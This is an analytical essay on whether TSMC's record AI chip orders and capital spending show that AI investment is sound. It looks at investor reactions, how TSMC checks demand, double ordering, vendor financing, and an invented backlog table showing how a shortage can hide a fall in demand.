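The estimates depend partly on what TSMC tells investors. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that the company said in October that future spending would be much larger than today's. A high estimate also does not rule out a bubble. If AI demand fails, a larger budget leaves TSMC with more idle factories.

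Investors have not always found TSMC's results reassuring. Qasim and Tyagi reported in *TSMC postQ* (2026) that analysts raised their revenue and profit forecasts in July, but the higher capex weighed on sentiment. On 15 October TSMC announced a record quarterly profit, and Taiwan's stock index fell 1,655 points the same day, according to BusinessNext's *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？* (2026). 张 reported that TSMC's US-listed shares fell almost 3% in overnight trading, then recovered to a loss of 0.6% as details of the results came out. The shares also dropped amid a wider AI sell-off, Deutscher reported in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (2026).

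The causes of the sell-off lay mostly outside TSMC. 박 lists calls to slow AI development, doubts about the returns on AI investment and how companies would finance it, and fear of higher US interest rates. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron also fell sharply. DIGITIMES's *模型訓練放緩聲浪難擋AI推論需求衝高 算力戰場轉向電力瓶頸* (2026) reports that the calls came in September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman. TSMC's record quarter could not resolve these worries, because they are about future spending and its returns.

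Some of the doubts came from chip executives. In the BusinessNext interview, technology commentator Wu Jinrong said that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and Broadcom's, Hock Tan, had told a DBS Bank forum that money for AI might run short and that demand could then fall. This account is second-hand, but Broadcom sells AI chips, so its chief executive had no obvious reason to play down demand. Wu himself thought TSMC's call suggested that demand was not weakening, and he guessed that the company's 2027 capex could reach about $80 billion.

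The combined optimistic argument is that TSMC's strong orders mean the investment is sound, because TSMC sees nearly the whole market, risks its own money and checks demand for itself.

### A view of nearly the whole market

TSMC makes most of the competing AI chips, so it is less likely than any one chip designer to mistake a gain in market share for growth in the whole market. It also learns about new designs early, and Wei said in July that the company had "a very good idea" of its customers' plans for several years ahead.

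TSMC makes AI chips for competing designers, but many of those chips end up with the same few cloud providers. If those providers all overestimate what AI will earn, TSMC will receive strong orders from every designer at once. Seeing orders from many designers helps TSMC avoid misjudging which one will win, but it offers much less protection against an error that all the buyers share.

TSMC's sales data do not show how much of a data centre's computing capacity is in use or what customers pay for it. TSMC has to ask the cloud providers for that information.

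### TSMC's own money

In January Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei for his view on investors' concern about a bubble. Wei took this as a question about whether AI demand was real and said, "I'm also very nervous about it." The company had just set a larger capital budget, and he said spending it carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

TSMC's capital spending is better evidence of demand than an optimistic forecast, because TSMC stands to lose its own money. Wu applied the same reasoning to A14, the process due in 2028, saying that a company as cautious as TSMC would commit so much money only if customers had already reserved the capacity.

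TSMC also has reasons to build capacity that do not depend on confidence in AI. In July Hariharan asked whether pressure from competitors affected its plans, and Wei said TSMC always considered the competition. In October he said the company did not intend to leave business to others. Samsung can invest large profits from memory chips, and Intel has US government support. Because switching foundries takes years, a customer that TSMC turns away may not come back. TSMC could therefore reasonably build more capacity than its own forecast of AI demand requires.

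TSMC can reassign production lines between processes and products, so its factories are useful for more than AI. This limits its loss if AI orders fall, which means it needs less certainty about AI demand before it builds.

However, other products could replace only so much lost AI revenue. HPC revenue is now more than three times phone revenue, so if it fell by a third, phone revenue would have to roughly double to make up the loss. TSMC would still lose a great deal if AI demand collapsed, and its spending is good evidence that its managers expect orders to last.

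TSMC's figures are weaker evidence that the buyers of AI chips will make a profit. TSMC's customers pay after about 28 days on average, so it keeps the money from past sales whether or not the chips earn back their cost. TSMC does need orders to continue long enough to pay for its factories. Buyers who keep losing money will eventually stop ordering, but that could take years.

### How TSMC checks demand

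TSMC has described more extensive checks on each of its calls since January, except April's. Before the January call, Wei spent three to four months talking to customers and to the cloud providers, "all of them". He said they had shown him evidence that AI helped their business and financial returns. One large provider told him AI had improved its social media software and was attracting more users. Wei also looked at the companies' finances and concluded that "they are very rich".

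Laura Chen of Citigroup asked on the same call whether there would be enough electricity for the data centres. Wei had asked a cloud provider the same question, and it said it had begun planning its power supply five to six years earlier. It told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and asked him not to pay attention to other constraints. TSMC looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems anyway, and Wei found everything "so far, so good".

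By June, TSMC's C.C. Wei had added electricity to chip capacity in his list of the main bottlenecks, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026). In July he said TSMC was checking the location and progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. In October he said TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply in the US. He said the findings were good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

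Chen asked in October how TSMC would avoid overbuilding if power, money or other components ran short. According to 박, TSMC said it had considered the cloud providers' capital spending, finances, construction and power supply, and still estimated that demand exceeded supply.

These checks are weaker because the buyers supply much of the evidence. Cloud providers want TSMC to build more capacity, since a shortage limits their growth and spare capacity would cost them little. The provider that told Wei to concentrate on chips clearly stood to benefit from that advice. TSMC has not published the evidence it saw, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the reported benefit came from AI or whether it covered the cost.

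Site inspections are more independent, because TSMC's staff can see whether a building and its power connection exist. But the inspections mainly show whether buyers can install the chips on time. Less than a month after the October call, DIGITIMES's *AI投資疑慮突升、晶片需求反更火 供應鏈擴產腳步不停歇* (2026) reported that construction delays and trouble getting power and permits might postpone hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending, though its headline described chip demand as even stronger. Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, had already warned that local opposition in parts of the US could slow construction in the short term, according to 三立新聞網.

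These reports do not directly contradict Wei, whose teams may have visited different projects. Construction delays can also leave total investment unchanged. But a buyer with nowhere to install its chips has a reason to postpone orders, even if it still expects AI to be profitable.

### Customers' forecasts and double ordering

In July, Hariharan asked how TSMC turned its customers' forecasts into a plan for new capacity. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said chief executives have to be aggressive and their forecasts reflect that. TSMC therefore makes its own judgment, which he said "might not be correct".

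A related problem in chip shortages is double ordering. Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order may ask for more than they need, or order the same parts from several suppliers. When supply improves, they cancel the extra orders and apparent demand falls. Wei did not use the term or accuse customers of doing this.

The forecasts TSMC receives can add up to more than actual demand even if nobody places a false order. Suppose a cloud provider plans to buy one million accelerators, and two competing designers each expect to win 70% of the order. Each gives TSMC an honest forecast of 700,000 chips. The two forecasts total 1.4 million, 40% more than the cloud provider will buy.

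To catch such errors, TSMC compares a "bottom-up" estimate, built from customers' requests, with a "top-down" estimate of the whole market. It also talks to cloud providers, who know which forecasts overlap. TSMC has not disclosed how much it reduces its customers' figures, and a top-down estimate will still be too high if the cloud providers' own plans are too high.

### Orders and returns

Strong orders show that buyers are willing and able to spend. Even if TSMC measured demand perfectly, its figures would not show whether those buyers will earn the money back. That depends on what customers later pay for AI services, or how much AI adds to the buyers' other businesses.

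Suppose a cloud provider spends $10 billion on AI servers that last five years. To recover the purchase price, it must earn $2 billion a year from them after running costs. If it earns only $1.5 billion a year, it loses $2.5 billion over the five years. In either case, TSMC receives the same revenue for the chips at the beginning.

Wei's remark that the cloud providers are rich therefore matters less than it may seem. A rich company is less likely to default or cancel an order for lack of cash, but it can also keep funding a bad investment for longer. A more direct test is to check in the buyers' accounts whether cash from operations covers capital spending, and how much of that cash comes from customers who pay for AI.

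Some buyers also get money from the companies that sell them chips. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said TSMC's direct customers were financing and investing in AI demand, and asked whether TSMC was considering doing the same. Wei said, "So far, no, TSMC don't do this kind of financial arrangement."

Chip designers' investments in their customers can make demand look stronger than it is. If a designer invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends it on the designer's chips, the designer records $1 billion of sales without any new money from users of AI. The investment may still pay off if the AI company later earns enough, but if the company fails, the designer loses both its stake and a customer.

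TSMC's policy protects it from losing money on loans to AI companies. Its revenue can still depend on such loans, because a chip designer whose customers buy with borrowed money orders the chips from TSMC and pays for them in the normal way. TSMC's revenue figures do not separate these orders from others.

### How a shortage can hide a fall in demand

When orders exceed capacity, TSMC's sales depend mainly on how much it can produce. Its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박, so a sudden rise in orders can leave a large backlog. If new orders then fall, TSMC can keep its factories full by working through that backlog.

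In the following invented example, new orders start 40% above capacity and fall in the third quarter. Capacity grows by 10 units a quarter, prices stay the same and customers wait for their chips.

| Quarter | New orders | Capacity | Sales | Unfilled orders at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 140 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 20 |
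| 5 | 100 | 140 | 120 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 |

New orders fall by 29% in the third quarter, yet sales reach a record in that quarter and again in the next. Sales start to fall only in the fifth quarter, and by the sixth a third of the capacity is idle. Sales would take longer to fall if capacity expanded more slowly. If capacity stayed at 110 after the second quarter, sales would remain level for another seven quarters.

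The problem would show up sooner if customers cancelled orders. If they withdrew all their unfilled orders at the start of the third quarter, sales would drop to 100 immediately. The backlog therefore protects TSMC only as long as customers still want the chips, and double ordering makes that protection less reliable.

Monthly sales figures would not solve the problem, because they also depend on output. TSMC's guidance for the next quarter could be accurate and still look healthy, as in the third quarter of the example. The most useful figures would be new orders, cancellations and the size of the backlog.

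TSMC's managers would notice a fall in orders before it affected sales, so their statements can reveal weakening demand earlier than the revenue figures. In October the company said it had seen no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reported. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said the gap between supply and demand remained large, but that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their requests.

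### How long Wei expects demand to last

Wei is more confident in AI over the long term than in any particular year. In January he said AI demand looked "endless". Asked whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, he answered: "I will tell you the truth - I do not know."

Wei was similarly careful in July, when Hariharan asked whether chips would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip in between. The timing matters, as TSMC found after 2021, when growth arrived later than planned.

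A dip in 2028 would come just as TSMC's additional N3 factories in Tainan and Japan were due to start production. If demand recovered by 2030, TSMC could still fill them and justify its investment, since it has kept older processes busy for years by bringing in new customers. But the recovery could come too late for cloud providers that had bought accelerators before the dip. Nvidia's chips improve so much with each generation that by 2030 those accelerators would be competing with much faster ones.
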